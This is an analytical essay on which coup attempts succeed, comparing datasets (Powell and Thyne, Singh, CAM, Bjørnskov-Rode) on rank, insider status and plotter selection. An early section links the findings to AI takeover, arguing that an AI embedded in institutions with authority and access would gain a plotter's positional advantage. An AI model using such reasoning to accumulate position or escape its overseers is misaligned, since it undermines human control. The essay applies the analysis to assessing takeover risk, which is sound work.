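# Rank, Position and Planning as Predictors of Coup Success, and What They Imply for AI Takeover

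## What a coup is and how success is counted

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by people inside a state to remove the person who governs it. Soldiers lead most coups. There have been nearly 500 attempts since 1950, more of them in Africa than anywhere else, and about half succeeded. Political scientists have long asked which countries are prone to coups. A narrower question is why some attempts succeed. Officers at the top of the hierarchy succeed far more often than their juniors, perhaps because they have better plans, more soldiers, or a position from which they can persuade everyone else that the outcome is settled. The explanation also interests people who worry about artificial intelligence, since an AI system that tried to take power would face a similar problem.

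### Which events count

Much of the research uses a dataset that Powell and Thyne published in 2011 and still update. Their paper, *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state insiders to remove the sitting executive. The target must be the chief executive, not a minister or a policy. The attempt must break the law, so the Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008 had not attempted a coup. Someone must also make a visible move to take power. This excludes plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent to justify arrests. The definition does not require violence, and most coups are bloodless.

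Powell and Thyne count coup attempts by civilian insiders as well as by soldiers. Politicians often start a coup on their own, and the army decides afterwards whether it will work. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia tried this and failed because he could not win over the military. Powell and Thyne include civilians because counting only soldiers' attempts would leave out cases like Dia's and make coups look more successful than they are.

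These tests exclude many events that have been called coups. Powell and Thyne pooled fourteen earlier datasets, checked the 1,259 alleged coups one by one, and excluded about 800. The excluded cases included 171 for which they found no evidence that anything had happened, 167 that never reached an overt move, and 153 that were rebel offensives.

A mutiny is not a coup attempt, because mutineers disobey their commanders, usually over pay or conditions, without trying to bring down the government. In 2025 soldiers at a garrison in Termit, Niger, rebelled over poor living conditions and supply shortages and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate, as the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou recounts in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). They did not march on the presidency. Observers disagreed about how to classify a later case, on 29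 August 2026, when soldiers fought forces loyal to the ruling junta for several hours in the capital, Niamey. Powell and Thyne provisionally recorded a coup attempt the same day, while The National called it a mutiny in its headline, *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). The classification depends on what the soldiers wanted, and soldiers who have just lost have good reason to be vague about that. The count of failures is therefore less reliable than the count of successes, which anyone can verify by looking at who holds the presidency. This uncertainty probably matters most for attempts by the lower ranks, who are also the most likely to mutiny.

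Revolutions and civil wars differ from coups in who takes part. Powell and Thyne don't count the student protests that led South Korea's President Rhee to resign in 1960, because no one inside the government had tried to seize power. They also leave out the major offensive that FMLN guerrillas launched in El Salvador in 1981, because no part of the state joined it, although the guerrillas urged soldiers to defect. They exclude foreign invasions for the same reason, such as Tanzania's overthrow of the Ugandan ruler Idi Amin in 1979. The removal of Iran's prime minister Mosaddeq in 1953 does count as a coup, because Iranians carried it out, even if the CIA backed them. A coup attempt can also turn into a longer conflict. The data list the attack by paramilitary forces on Sudan's army in April 2023 as an attempted coup, though months of fighting followed.

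A self-coup is a power grab by the leader who already holds office, for instance by dissolving parliament and ruling by decree. Powell and Thyne excluded 52 of these from their dataset. Other researchers include them. The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois that maintains a rival dataset, classed the assault on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as "an attempted auto-coup". Powell and Thyne's figures therefore contain no evidence about takeovers by sitting leaders, which limits their use for studying position, since a sitting leader has a stronger position than any general.

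### Seven days in power

Powell and Thyne call a coup successful if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days. By this rule, the Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. In the current version of their dataset, power held by the plotters' agents also counts.

The authors admit that the one-week threshold is "somewhat arbitrary". They considered a more meaningful test, on which a coup succeeds if it installs a government of the conspirators' choosing, but rejected it because it requires knowing what the conspirators wanted. For example, the officers who took over Mauritania in 2005 went on to hold elections and barred members of the military from standing, so it is hard to say whether their coup succeeded by that test. The one-week threshold is cruder, but anyone can check whether a coup meets it.

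A stricter version of the rule requires ten days. It reclassifies only coups that last seven days but collapse before the tenth, and there cannot be many of those, since failed attempts tend to collapse within hours or a few days. The exceptions would mostly be coups reversed by outside pressure. Powell told the broadcaster Voice of America that such reversals usually come within a week or so, which is uncomfortably close to the seven-day cutoff.

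Both versions of the rule measure whether the plotters seize power, not whether the new regime lasts or succeeds in other ways. The 1997 coup in Sierra Leone counts as a success even though West African states restored the elected government nine months later.

Under the seven-day rule, 227 of the 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010 succeeded, or 49.7 percent. The rate had barely changed by early October 2023, when VOA's *Coups in Africa* used the same dataset and counted 245 successes in 492 attempts, or 49.8 percent. At least four attempts have followed. Powell and Ben Hammou, in allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, describe successful coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025 and one in Benin that December which the government put down within a day. Adding these and the failure in Niger gives 247 successes in 496 attempts, still 49.8 percent. This count may miss an attempt or two,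 but even five more failures would only lower the rate to 49.3 percent. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne announced "substantial revisions" to the dataset, which could change the rate more.

This steady average hides large changes in Africa, where plotters succeeded in 61 percent of attempts in the 1960s, 36 percent in the 2000s and 64 percent between 2020 and October 2023, though the last figure rests on only fourteen cases. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. The success rate is 54 percent if the conspiracies are excluded and 41 percent if they are counted as failures. None of these numbers is the chance that an officer with a grievance and a plan would take power, since most such officers presumably never try.

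### Rank, position and planning quality

Rank is a plotter's formal grade in the military. Armies differ, but the ladder looks roughly like this in most of them:

| Unit | Approximate size | Usual commander |
|---|---|---|
| Platoon | 30 to 50 soldiers | Lieutenant |
| Company | 100 to 200 | Captain or major |
| Battalion | 500 to 1,000 | Lieutenant colonel |
| Brigade | 3,000 to 5,000 | Colonel or brigadier |
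| Division | 10,000 to 20,000 | Major general |
| Field army | 50,000 or more | Lieutenant general or general |

Researchers usually group military ranks into a few broad categories. In *Coup leaders*, Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023) sorted the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020 into civilians and junior, mid-ranking and senior officers. Senior officers were the largest group, and civilians led only a few of the coups. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre criticize earlier datasets because the same rank can mean different things in different countries. In an army of only a few battalions, a lieutenant colonel may control a third of the country's soldiers, while a counterpart in a large army controls a fraction of one percent.

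A general may command no troops. Large armies need generals to run procurement, training, intelligence and personnel, and these officers have staffs instead of soldiers. In the United States even the Chief of Staff of the Army, the professional head of the service, is outside the operational chain of command, which runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the regional and functional commanders. A general who does lead a division does so through subordinates. An order to move passes from brigade commanders to battalion commanders, and then to the soldiers through captains, lieutenants and sergeants whom they know by name. If the officers in the middle refuse to pass the order on, the general has no practical control of the division.

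Position is the office, command, access and standing, apart from rank, that a plotter holds when the attempt begins. General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who took power in Niger in 2023, had commanded the guard that protected the president he overthrew. Many armies have officers of similar rank with far less access to the leader. Michael Randrianirina was only a colonel, but he became Madagascar's leader in October 2025 when his elite army unit sided with a mass uprising. Planning quality is how well the plotters prepare and carry out an attempt, regardless of who they are or how it ends.

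In a hypothetical republic, three officers each want to remove the president. A lieutenant general has the highest rank, but runs the army's pension office, with forty clerks and no soldiers, and hasn't spoken to a battalion commander in years. A major has the best position. The major commands the palace guard, sees the president every day, and is on good terms with the commanders of the other units in the capital. A captain has the best plan, having thought about the problem more carefully than anyone else in the country, but works at a remote supply depot and has no troops or connections.

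Now suppose the major acts on impulse, with hardly any plan, and wins. A dataset that records only rank will show a success for a mid-ranking officer, which looks like evidence against the value of seniority, although the major won because of position. Newspapers will probably describe the operation as well planned, because it succeeded. This second mistake is harder to avoid. Unless someone judges the plan without regard to the result, good planning will seem to predict success because people infer good planning from success.

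### Three pictures of a coup

How much each of these traits should matter depends on what kind of contest a coup is, and the political scientist Naunihal Singh distinguishes three possibilities. A coup may be a battle, which the side with more force and better tactics wins. The study *coups and regimes* finds that the literature mostly treats military power as decisive. Many coups are bloodless, which fits this view awkwardly but doesn't refute it, since a side that can see it would lose may give up without fighting. A coup may instead be more like a vote, which the plotters win if enough soldiers and citizens prefer them to the government. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) cites surveys in which 54 percent of Africans would accept a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power. But the public doesn't command the troops who could stop a coup.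 Finally, a coup may be a coordination problem, which the plotters win by shaping expectations. Most commanders have joined neither side when the coup starts, and each wants above all to avoid ending up with the losers, so each backs whichever side the others seem likely to back. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a playbook for American officials, comes close to this view when it warns that "perceptions can drive outcomes".

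Planning matters a lot in the battle picture, because surprise and good tactics can make up for small numbers. The coordination picture favours position, because officers more readily believe a coup will succeed when the person announcing it already seems to be in charge. Senior officers could do well on either account, so we cannot tell from their record alone which account is right.

Whether coups succeed mainly because of the plotters' planning or their position matters to people who study AI takeover, meaning scenarios in which AI systems seize control from the humans who are supposed to govern them. Much of the worry about such systems concerns how clever they may become. If planning quality decides coups, an AI that plans better than any human is dangerous almost regardless of its position. If position decides them, a brilliant plan from outside may be worth little, and the danger grows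 with the authority, access and trust that institutions give AI. An embedded AI, which already holds delegated tasks inside a government, military or company, would have some of the advantage of a well-placed officer, while an outside AI would start without it.

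## Success rates by the rank of the leaders

Where the data allow a comparison, coup attempts led from the top succeed much more often than others. In the dataset with the clearest figures, officers who already belonged to the political leadership succeeded about three times in four, and other officers fewer than three times in ten. Some research teams group coup leaders by rank and others by political standing, and they disagree about which events were coups.

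### Grouping leaders by rank

Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) covers military coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. It lists 471 attempts, 238 of them successful, according to the dataset comparison in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021). Singh sorts the attempts into three levels. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead those from the middle. Enlisted soldiers, sergeants and junior officers up to captain lead those from the bottom. The middle and bottom together account for 197 attempts, which leaves up to 274 for the top. Generals are a tiny fraction of any army, so they lead coups far out of proportion to their numbers.

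Singh argues that coups are more likely to succeed the higher the rank of their ringleaders, as Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. A simple comparison of success rates could mislead, because generals might mostly attempt coups in countries whose governments are so weak that any coup would work. Singh therefore tested a variety of economic, political and military factors using regression, which estimates how one factor relates to an outcome while holding others constant. Coups from the lower levels were strongly correlated with failure, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. The other factor that mattered was the outcome of earlier coups, with successful coups tending to follow successful ones.

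Singh also checked the results with several kinds of statistical model, which Sutton (2016) counts among the book's strengths in a review also titled *Seizing Power*. A fixed-effects model usually compares attempts within the same country, so lasting differences between countries cannot produce the result. A random-effects model allows for such differences but also uses comparisons across countries. Rare-events methods correct a bias that arises when the outcome seldom occurs. That correction matters more for predicting when coups are attempted than for predicting which ones succeed, because attempts are rare but about half of them succeed.

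None of these models shows why rank helps. Singh credits senior officers' ability to shape expectations, but Sutton points out that higher rank may simply bring more soldiers and weapons.

Orbach makes a different objection, that the starting date of 1950 is arbitrary. It leaves out the many coups in Europe, China and Japan between the world wars and fills the sample with African and Latin American cases. The criticism is fair, but one of Orbach's own examples fits Singh's pattern well. In February 1936, Japanese lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, assassinated several political and military leaders, and then became almost paralysed whenever they met senior officers. Within four days the army had turned against them. Orbach attributes their defeat mainly to the emperor, who ordered the generals to put the coup down, so the case is as much evidence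 of the emperor's authority as of the importance of the plotters' rank.

Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College, also grouped coup leaders purely by rank, in an article on why just under half of all coup attempts involve deaths (*Will there be blood?*, 2019). Her data cover 409 attempts from 1950 to 2017, of which 207 succeeded. Colonels and lower-ranking officers carried out 189 of the 409 attempts, or 46 percent. Like Singh, she draws the line between colonels and generals, and more than half of the attempts again fall above it.

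Eschenauer-Engler and Herre also group officers by rank, but they adjust for differences between countries' armies. Senior officers are still the largest group of coup leaders after this adjustment, so the high number of coups led by generals in the other datasets is probably not just a result of some armies giving many officers that rank.

### Grouping leaders by political standing

Albrecht and colleagues' Coup Agency and Mechanisms (CAM) dataset covers 477 coup attempts by military officers between 1950 and 2017. It classifies them by whether the leaders already belonged to the political elite, rather than by rank. Elite officers include defence ministers, chiefs of staff, the heads of the army, navy, air force or republican guard, and members of a ruling junta. Every other military coup is classed as a combat officer coup, even if a general leads it.

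They give two reasons for this choice. Many developing countries have promoted so many officers to senior ranks that a general's stars no longer indicate much influence. They also wanted to separate officers who share political power from officers for whom the army is a salaried job, because they were trying to explain which coups lead to democracy and expected outsiders to be more willing to break up the existing regime. They did not design the categories to predict success, so they probably did not draw the line where it would make the gap in success rates look large.

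The difference between rank and standing is clearest in Egypt. In 1952 Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led a group of officers, including General Muhammad Naguib, who overthrew the monarchy. In 1954 Nasser led a second coup to push Naguib aside. A dataset that classifies coups by whether the plotters included a general would class the first as senior and the second as mid-ranking. CAM does the reverse, because Nasser was a political outsider in 1952 but sat on the ruling junta by 1954, though he still ranked below Naguib. Both coups succeeded, so they don't show which classification predicts success better.

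De Bruin's data cover 381 of the 477 attempts in CAM, and the two methods classify 89 of those 381 differently, or 23 percent. Albrecht and colleagues coded 49 of the 89 as combat officer coups although a general was among the plotters, and 40 as elite officer coups although no general was. In the hypothetical republic described earlier, they would count the major who commands the palace guard as an elite officer, because the category includes the heads of such guards, but not the lieutenant general who runs the pension office.

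Elite officer coups succeeded 76.4 percent of the time and combat officer coups 29 percent. There were 286 combat officer coups, so the other 191 were elite. The percentages then correspond to about 146 successes for elite officers and 83 for combat officers, which add up to the 229 successes in the dataset. Elite officers were therefore 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Researchers often express such a gap as an odds ratio, where the odds are successes divided by failures:

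(146 ÷ 45) ÷ (83 ÷ 203) ≈ 7.9

If the attempts are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio is about 5 to 12. One coup in a country can affect the next, so the interval should probably be wider, but chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap this large.

The regional figures fit the same pattern. Combat officers led 66 percent of the attempts in sub-Saharan Africa, where 83 of 181 succeeded, but only 45 percent in Asia, where 35 of 62 succeeded. Applying the two worldwide success rates to each region's mix of leaders gives an expected 82 successes in Africa and 34 in Asia. The expected number is also within two of the actual number in the Americas and in the Middle East and North Africa. The fit is worse in Europe, with seven successes expected and four observed, but Europe had only fifteen attempts. Africa and the Americas supply two-thirds of the data used to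 calculate the worldwide rates, so a close fit there is partly to be expected. Asia's higher success rate is better evidence, and it seems to come mostly from the ranks of its coup leaders.

Elite officers may succeed more often partly because they choose better moments. Koehler and Albrecht (2019), in *Revolutions and the Military*, identified 77 mass uprisings since 1945 that threatened to bring down a non-democratic government. All 22 coup attempts they found during these uprisings succeeded, and senior commanders led most of them. In such a crisis the commanders are already meeting continuously, as Egypt's did before they removed Hosni Mubarak in 2011, and the president they depose might have fallen anyway. But there are too few of these cases to explain the gap. Even if all 22 were elite officer coups, removing them would leave elite officers with 124 successes in 169 attempts, or 73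 percent.

Gaps in the historical record could also distort the figures. Albrecht and colleagues started from Powell and Thyne's list, added 37 events and dropped 34, some because they could not identify the plotters. Unidentified plotters were probably more often obscure officers who failed than generals who won, so dropping those events may have inflated the success rate for combat officers. But even if all 34 had been failed combat officer coups, including them would only lower that rate from 29 percent to 26.

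A harder problem is that each coup gets a single label, even though junior and senior officers sometimes act together. Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge that a two-way split handles such coups poorly. The outcome can also influence who appears to have led. Junior officers who are winning may find a general willing to become the public face of the coup, while a general who quietly encouraged a failed attempt has reason to deny it. Both would make seniority look more useful than it was. Classifying leaders by the offices they held before the coup reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to decide who the leader was.

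Other researchers have distinguished insiders from outsiders in similar ways. *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced Colpus, a global dataset that records the relationship between coup leaders and the ruling regime. *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* (Sudduth, 2020) separates members of the ruling coalition, who have access to its decisions, from people in the state who lack that access. Sierra Leone had a coup of each kind during its civil war. Young junior officers and soldiers took power in 1992 and, as in Egypt, became insiders by winning. In 1996, high-ranking members of their junta removed its leader.

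Despite their poor record, combat officers led 36 of the 54 attempts between 2000 and 2017, a slightly larger share than in the whole period. Either many of them misjudge their chances, or those who go ahead have some reason to expect better odds than average. If plotters do select favorable moments, the success rates are harder to interpret.

### Civilian leaders

Most of these datasets contain few or no civilian-led coups, largely because of how they define a coup. The political scientist Samuel Finer limited the term to actions by the armed forces, and Powell and Thyne found a similarly narrow focus in six of the other sources they reviewed. CAM excludes events with non-military leaders, and Singh's data cover military coups. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre include civilians but found only a small number.

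*Bjørnskov-Rode regime data version 6.1*, by the economists Bjørnskov and Rode (2025), covers 1950 to 2024 and uses a broader definition that yields many more cases. The plotters need only a current or past link to the state, so a dismissed minister can qualify. An earlier release, which ran to 2018, listed 537 attempts. Current or former members of the military led 393, civilians 132 and members of royal families 12. Civilians succeeded about 35 percent of the time, while soldiers and royals succeeded almost exactly half the time.

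Civilians might do badly because they have no troops. A prime minister has more political authority than most generals, but cannot order a battalion to surround the palace unless its commander agrees. The 35 percent figure is weak evidence for this explanation because it combines serving ministers with people who had lost their government posts, and the two groups may have had very different chances. It also depends on whom researchers list as the leader. If a politician starts a coup and a general completes it, they may well list the general, but a failed attempt is likely to stay under the politician's name. The record suggests that political office without military support is a weak position, but we can't tell from it how weak.

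The table sets out the datasets side by side.

| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | How leaders are grouped | Result by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 (51%) | Rank: top, middle, bottom | Success rises with rank; 197 attempts from middle and bottom |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 (51%) | Rank | 189 attempts by colonels and below |
| Albrecht and colleagues (CAM) | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 (48%) | Membership of the political elite | Elite officers 76.4%, combat officers 29% |
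| Eschenauer-Engler and Herre | 1950–2020 | 474 | – | Rank, adjusted for the structure of each army; civilians separate | Senior officers the largest group, civilians few |
| Bjørnskov and Rode, earlier release | 1950–2018 | 537 | 243 (45%) | Military, civilian or royal | Military and royal about 50%, civilian 35% |

### Rank or insider status

The datasets agree that senior people lead a disproportionate share of coups, and Singh finds that they succeed more often, as do Albrecht and colleagues. The datasets also agree that close to half of all coups succeed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the teams borrow from one another. CAM was developed from Powell and Thyne's list, and the Cline Center recently added 47 events to its own data after examining Colpus. The agreement about seniority is stronger evidence because deciding who led each coup took separate research.

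It is harder to say whether formal rank or insider status better predicts success. A direct test would compare outcomes in the 89 attempts on which the two methods disagree. If insider status is the better predictor, the 40 coups by insiders without a general should have succeeded at a higher rate than the 49 coups by outsiders with one. Albrecht and colleagues do not make this comparison in their article, but the totals allow a rough indirect test.

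If only insider status matters, and a general among the plotters makes no difference, then attempts led by insiders have a 76 percent chance of success and those led by outsiders have a 29 percent chance. Regrouping the CAM attempts by whether a general took part would put some outsiders in the group with generals and some insiders in the group without. The two success rates would then be closer together, at about 65 percent with a general and 36 percent without.

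If instead only rank mattered, the gap in success rates between coups with and without a general would have to be wider than the gap between the CAM categories, because 89 attempts are in the wrong category for their leaders' rank. To produce the categories' success rates of 76 and 29 percent, coups with a general would have to succeed about 92 percent of the time, and coups without one about 16 percent.

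Singh's totals make the 92 percent figure hard to believe. At that rate, the 274 attempts from the top would have produced about 253 successes, more than the 238 in the entire dataset. Rates of 65 and 36 percent would produce about 248 successes from all levels combined, which is much closer to the actual total. De Bruin's data contain 207 successes, compared with 210 predicted by the same two rates and about 233 predicted by the rank-only rates.

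This calculation assumes that the two methods agree on the attempts missing from De Bruin's data, although further disagreements would make the rank-only rates still more extreme. It also counts every attempt that Singh and De Bruin did not assign to the lower ranks as led by a general, though in some of those the leaders' rank may have been unknown. The three datasets also don't contain exactly the same coups. Even so, the calculation suggests that rank alone cannot account for the pattern and that insider status is probably the better predictor. It does not show that rank is irrelevant among officers with similar access to power.

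Insider status also combines several advantages. A chief of staff may have loyal troops, good information, a national reputation and regular meetings with the president. The 76 percent success rate reflects all of these, so classifying leaders by office cannot show how much of it comes from commanding soldiers and how much from other commanders expecting the leader to win.

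## Why attempted coups are not a random sample of plots

Plotters choose whether and when to attempt a coup. An officer who wants to overthrow the president but sees little chance of winning can wait for years, and most such officers never appear in any dataset. Researchers count only the attempts whose leaders thought the odds were good enough. Because of this selection effect, a group's success rate partly reflects how much risk the group will accept. Elite officers could have a better record than combat officers simply because they are more cautious.

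### The launch rule

Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D’État?*, treat the decision to launch a coup as a gamble. A plotter gains B from success and loses C from failure, both measured against life without a coup. If p is the chance of success, the expected gain is

pB − (1 − p)C

The plotter should move once this reaches zero, which happens when

p = C ÷ (B + C)

An army chief who already has money, influence and regular access to the president would benefit only somewhat from taking the presidency, and could lose everything if the coup failed. If the gain B is 1 and the loss C is 3, the army chief should wait for a 75 percent chance of success. A captain on a low salary might also have 3 to lose, but 7 to gain, and should then act at a 30 percent chance.

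These thresholds are close to the success rates that Albrecht and colleagues found, 76.4 percent for elite officers and 29 percent for combat officers. If each group launched coups exactly at its threshold, the difference in stakes alone would produce a similar gap, even if a high position gave no advantage once the coup began. The rule would also explain why combat officers keep attempting coups, since a large prize would make a low chance of success acceptable to them.

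The values of B and C here are illustrative, and nobody has good measurements of the real ones. At the threshold, the odds of success equal C ÷ B, so to produce an odds ratio of 7.9 between the groups, elite officers would need to have about eight times as much to lose, relative to what they could gain, as combat officers do. Both groups risk prison or execution, so most of the difference would have to come from the gains.

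Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Suppose the army chief expects the president to order a purge, and would lose 2 by not acting. A coup is then worth trying at a 25 percent chance of success instead of 75. Idi Amin faced something like this in 1971, when Uganda's President Obote was trying to remove him from his command. Amin overthrew Obote before he could do so. Rulers have most reason to purge the officers who could most easily replace them, so the fear of a purge probably makes elite officers less cautious than their comfortable lives would suggest.

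### Where good chances come from

Stakes cannot explain the whole pattern, because an army chief who insists on a 75 percent chance of success can act only when such a chance arises. If position gave no advantage, those chances would be rare and elite officers would seldom attempt coups. But they led 191 of the 477 attempts in Albrecht and colleagues' data. In a hypothetical army with 20 elite officers and 2,000 others, that share would make each elite officer about 67 times as likely as each of the others to lead an attempt. Elite officers must therefore have better opportunities, since they attempt coups far more often despite demanding better odds.

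A senior position could plausibly improve a plotter's odds. A chief of staff knows which units are in the capital, hears about the president's movements, and can sound out other commanders at ordinary meetings. Elite officers may also be more ambitious than other officers, which would help explain why they attempt so many coups. But ambition alone would lead to more attempts with worse odds, because officers who value power more will accept a lower chance of success.

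Selection can even hide the value of position. In the hypothetical republic, the major who commands the palace guard and the captain at the supply depot might have the same stakes, and each might attempt a coup once the chance of success reached 50 percent. The major might get such a chance every year and the captain once in a career, but attempts by either would succeed half the time. The major's advantage would appear only in the number of attempts, so the gap in success rates could understate how much position matters.

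A plot's chance of success sometimes jumps well past the threshold at which plotters are willing to act. A mass uprising like those that Koehler and Albrecht studied can, within days, make a hopeless plot almost certain to succeed. Some of the elite officers' success probably comes from being able to act when this happens, however much risk they are willing to take.

Plotters also decide whether to launch a coup based on the chance of success they believe they have, which may be wrong. Suppose a hundred captains would each launch a coup if they thought it had at least a 30 percent chance of success. The true chance is 20 percent, but half of them estimate it at 40 percent and the other half at zero. Only the fifty optimists act, and they succeed 20 percent of the time. An army chief with the same stakes who knew the true chance would not act. Poor information thus lowers a group's success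 rate because members who overestimate their chances launch coups they would otherwise avoid. Good information is one of the advantages of a high position, so this part of the gap would be an effect of position too.

### Capozza's model

*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) formally models the decision to launch a coup. In the model, a core of plotters moves as soon as its prospects justify the "risk of hanging". The success rate therefore measures the plotters' ratio of risk to reward, not the strength of the governments they attack. If plotters stand to gain about as much as they stand to lose, the rate will be near one-half. It should also hold steady as coups become rarer, because plotters who face stronger governments find fewer openings but wait for the same odds.

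Once the coup begins, other members of the elite must choose sides. The outcome depends on their decisive weight, which in the model comes from arms, command and proximity. The commander of a palace guard has some of each. Capozza writes that "a mass mob is not a small coup" because people who have none of the three add nothing, however many there are.

Because the winners purge the losers, uncommitted people hurry to join a side before the result is known. A reputation for savagery therefore helps a side, but only up to a point. Purges also harm those who carry them out, and a junta that inspires enough fear is no longer worth joining. Extreme terror removes the risk of a coup altogether because it leaves a state that nobody wants to capture. Capozza also concludes that indiscriminate terror topples regimes while selective terror protects them, presumably because loyalty brings no safety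 when the ruler punishes people at random.

Capozza also claims that the success rate is highest "for the actors with the least firepower". This cannot be true of civilians in general, who succeeded less often than soldiers in Bjørnskov and Rode's data. It is more plausible for senior insiders who have authority and access but few troops under their direct control. In Capozza's model, their success rate would be high because they require better odds before they act. They could still need their authority and access to get those odds.

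The worldwide evidence fits the model fairly well. The success rate has stayed close to one-half for decades while attempts have become less common. *Prospective Impact of Expected Coup Outcomes on Coup Attempts* (Zhu 2024) also finds that success rates are near one-half across types of government, even though rates of attempts are very different. Military regimes account for 5.6 percent of country-years and more than 22 percent of coups, while dominant-party regimes account for 22.6 percent of country-years and 16.7 percent of coups. Military regimes face about five times as many attempts per year as dominant-party regimes.

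The fit is much worse for individual countries. In Powell and Thyne's data, nine of thirteen coup attempts succeeded in Haiti, compared with none of thirteen in Venezuela. If each Venezuelan attempt had an even chance of success, the probability of thirteen straight failures would be about 1 in 8,000. Perhaps Venezuelan plotters accepted unusually low chances of success or kept underestimating the government. If they kept underestimating it, the success rate does contain information about the regime, contrary to Capozza's claim. The large swings in Africa's success rate are also hard to explain unless the plotters' stakes changed a great deal or different kinds of people began to lead coups.

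### Plots that never reach execution

Many plots end before anyone acts on them. Of the 1,161 events that the Cline Center lists, 281, or almost a quarter, are conspiracies that were never carried out. The Cline Center's earlier description of the data (2020) calls them "thwarted conspiracies". The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) also counts plots separately, while Powell and Thyne leave them out.

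The 281 conspiracies are only the plots that someone discovered and reported. If a key commander refuses to join and the plotters give up, there may be no record unless one of them talks. Officers who consider a coup and decide against it leave even less evidence. None of these missing plots brought its members to power, so the success rate among all plots must be lower than the 41 percent in the Cline Center's full list, but nobody can say by how much.

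Even the count of known plots depends on where researchers look. The Cline Center previously listed 443 realized coups, 352 failed attempts and 205 conspiracies through the end of 2023. The current version covers only about two more years but lists 161 more events. According to its version history, 113 of them came from checking Colpus and the cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded. Realized coups rose by 7 percent, failed attempts by 16 percent and conspiracies by 37 percent. Successful coups are hard to miss, so a wider search mostly adds failed attempts and conspiracies.

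The missing plots could distort the comparison between elite and combat officers in either direction. Captains may have to recruit more people, which gives the police more chances to find an informer. If the police stop many of their weaker plots, the surviving attempts make captains look more successful than they are. A chief of staff can more easily drop a weak plan unnoticed, which could make elite officers look more successful instead. A breakdown of conspiracies by the leader's position would help, though the police may not know who the leader was.

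### Modelling attempts and outcomes together

Some researchers try to correct for selection statistically. They estimate one equation for whether a coup attempt occurs in a country in a given year, and another for whether it succeeds. This selection model allows the unmeasured influences on attempts to be related to those on success. For example, a president's loss of the army's support would make both an attempt and its success more likely, and plotters may notice that loss long before it shows up in any dataset.

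Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) applies a selection model to a global sample from 1961 to 2000. It examines two ways leaders protect themselves from their own armies. They can set up counterweight forces, which make it harder for soldiers to coordinate a plot, or give the army more money and equipment. Powell expected the extra resources to make officers less willing to attempt a coup but more likely to succeed if they did. The results suggest that both methods deter attempts, and that the characteristics of the military matter far more than economic conditions. If Powell is right about resources, the same factor can reduce attempts and raise the success rate, so comparing success rates alone would be misleading.

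*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) links the two equations more closely through a global game, a coordination game in which each player has slightly different information. Each potential participant joins if the chance of success seems to be above a cutoff, which is again C ÷ (B + C). The paper uses Cline Center data on 10,764 country-years between 1950 and 2021, of which 839 had at least one coup event. Higher incomes, faster growth, greater democracy and longer-lived regimes go with fewer attempts, but these factors hardly predict which attempts succeed. This may be partly because there is less evidence about success, as only 398 of the 5,076 country-years in the main estimates had a coup.

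In their model, an attempt occurs whenever participants would benefit from a successful coup, even if the government is too strong to overthrow, so the model lacks the selection Capozza describes. In its simplest version, a government's strength is roughly the share of potential participants who must join to bring it down. With the army chief's stakes of B = 1 and C = 3, a coup would bring down a government with a strength of up to 0.25. With the captain's stakes of B = 7 and C = 3, the limit would rise to 0.7. A bigger prize makes success more likely in this model because more people join, whereas under the launch rule it makes success less likely because plotters accept worse odds. Both effects could be real, since a large prize may tempt leaders to move early and also attract followers.

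Baker and colleagues classify 198 coup-years as weak attacks, meaning that few people took part. None of these attacks succeeded, but they appear to be the Cline Center's thwarted conspiracies, which by definition could not succeed. If so, they are evidence about how often governments discover plots, not about whether small coups fail. Leaving them out raises the success rate in the sample from 45 percent to 59 percent.

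These models also can't easily test the effect of the leader's position, because a year without an attempt has no coup leader whose rank or office could be entered in the equation for attempts. To do so, researchers would need data on individual officers, including the great majority who never tried to take power.

### How to isolate the effect of position

A convincing test would need some officers to gain or lose important posts for reasons unrelated to their loyalty, ambition or skill. Rulers usually make such appointments carefully, often with coups in mind. *Coups and Conflict* (Powell 2012) describes how the United States cut its army to eighty privates after the Revolutionary War and allowed no officer a rank above captain. But some armies rotate officers between posts on a fixed schedule. If the schedule happened to put one colonel in charge of a garrison in the capital and send a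 similar colonel to the border, comparing their later careers would help show the effect of the post itself.

Even then, comparing success rates only among those who attempted coups would be a mistake, because the post would also affect who made an attempt. Researchers should compare everyone who received a key post with everyone who did not, and count the successful coups in each group. This would measure the total effect of position, including any encouragement to try. To measure only its effect on an attempt's chance of success, they would also need something that changed officers' willingness to launch a coup but not their prospects. A pay cut would not work, for example, because it might also make other soldiers more willing to join.

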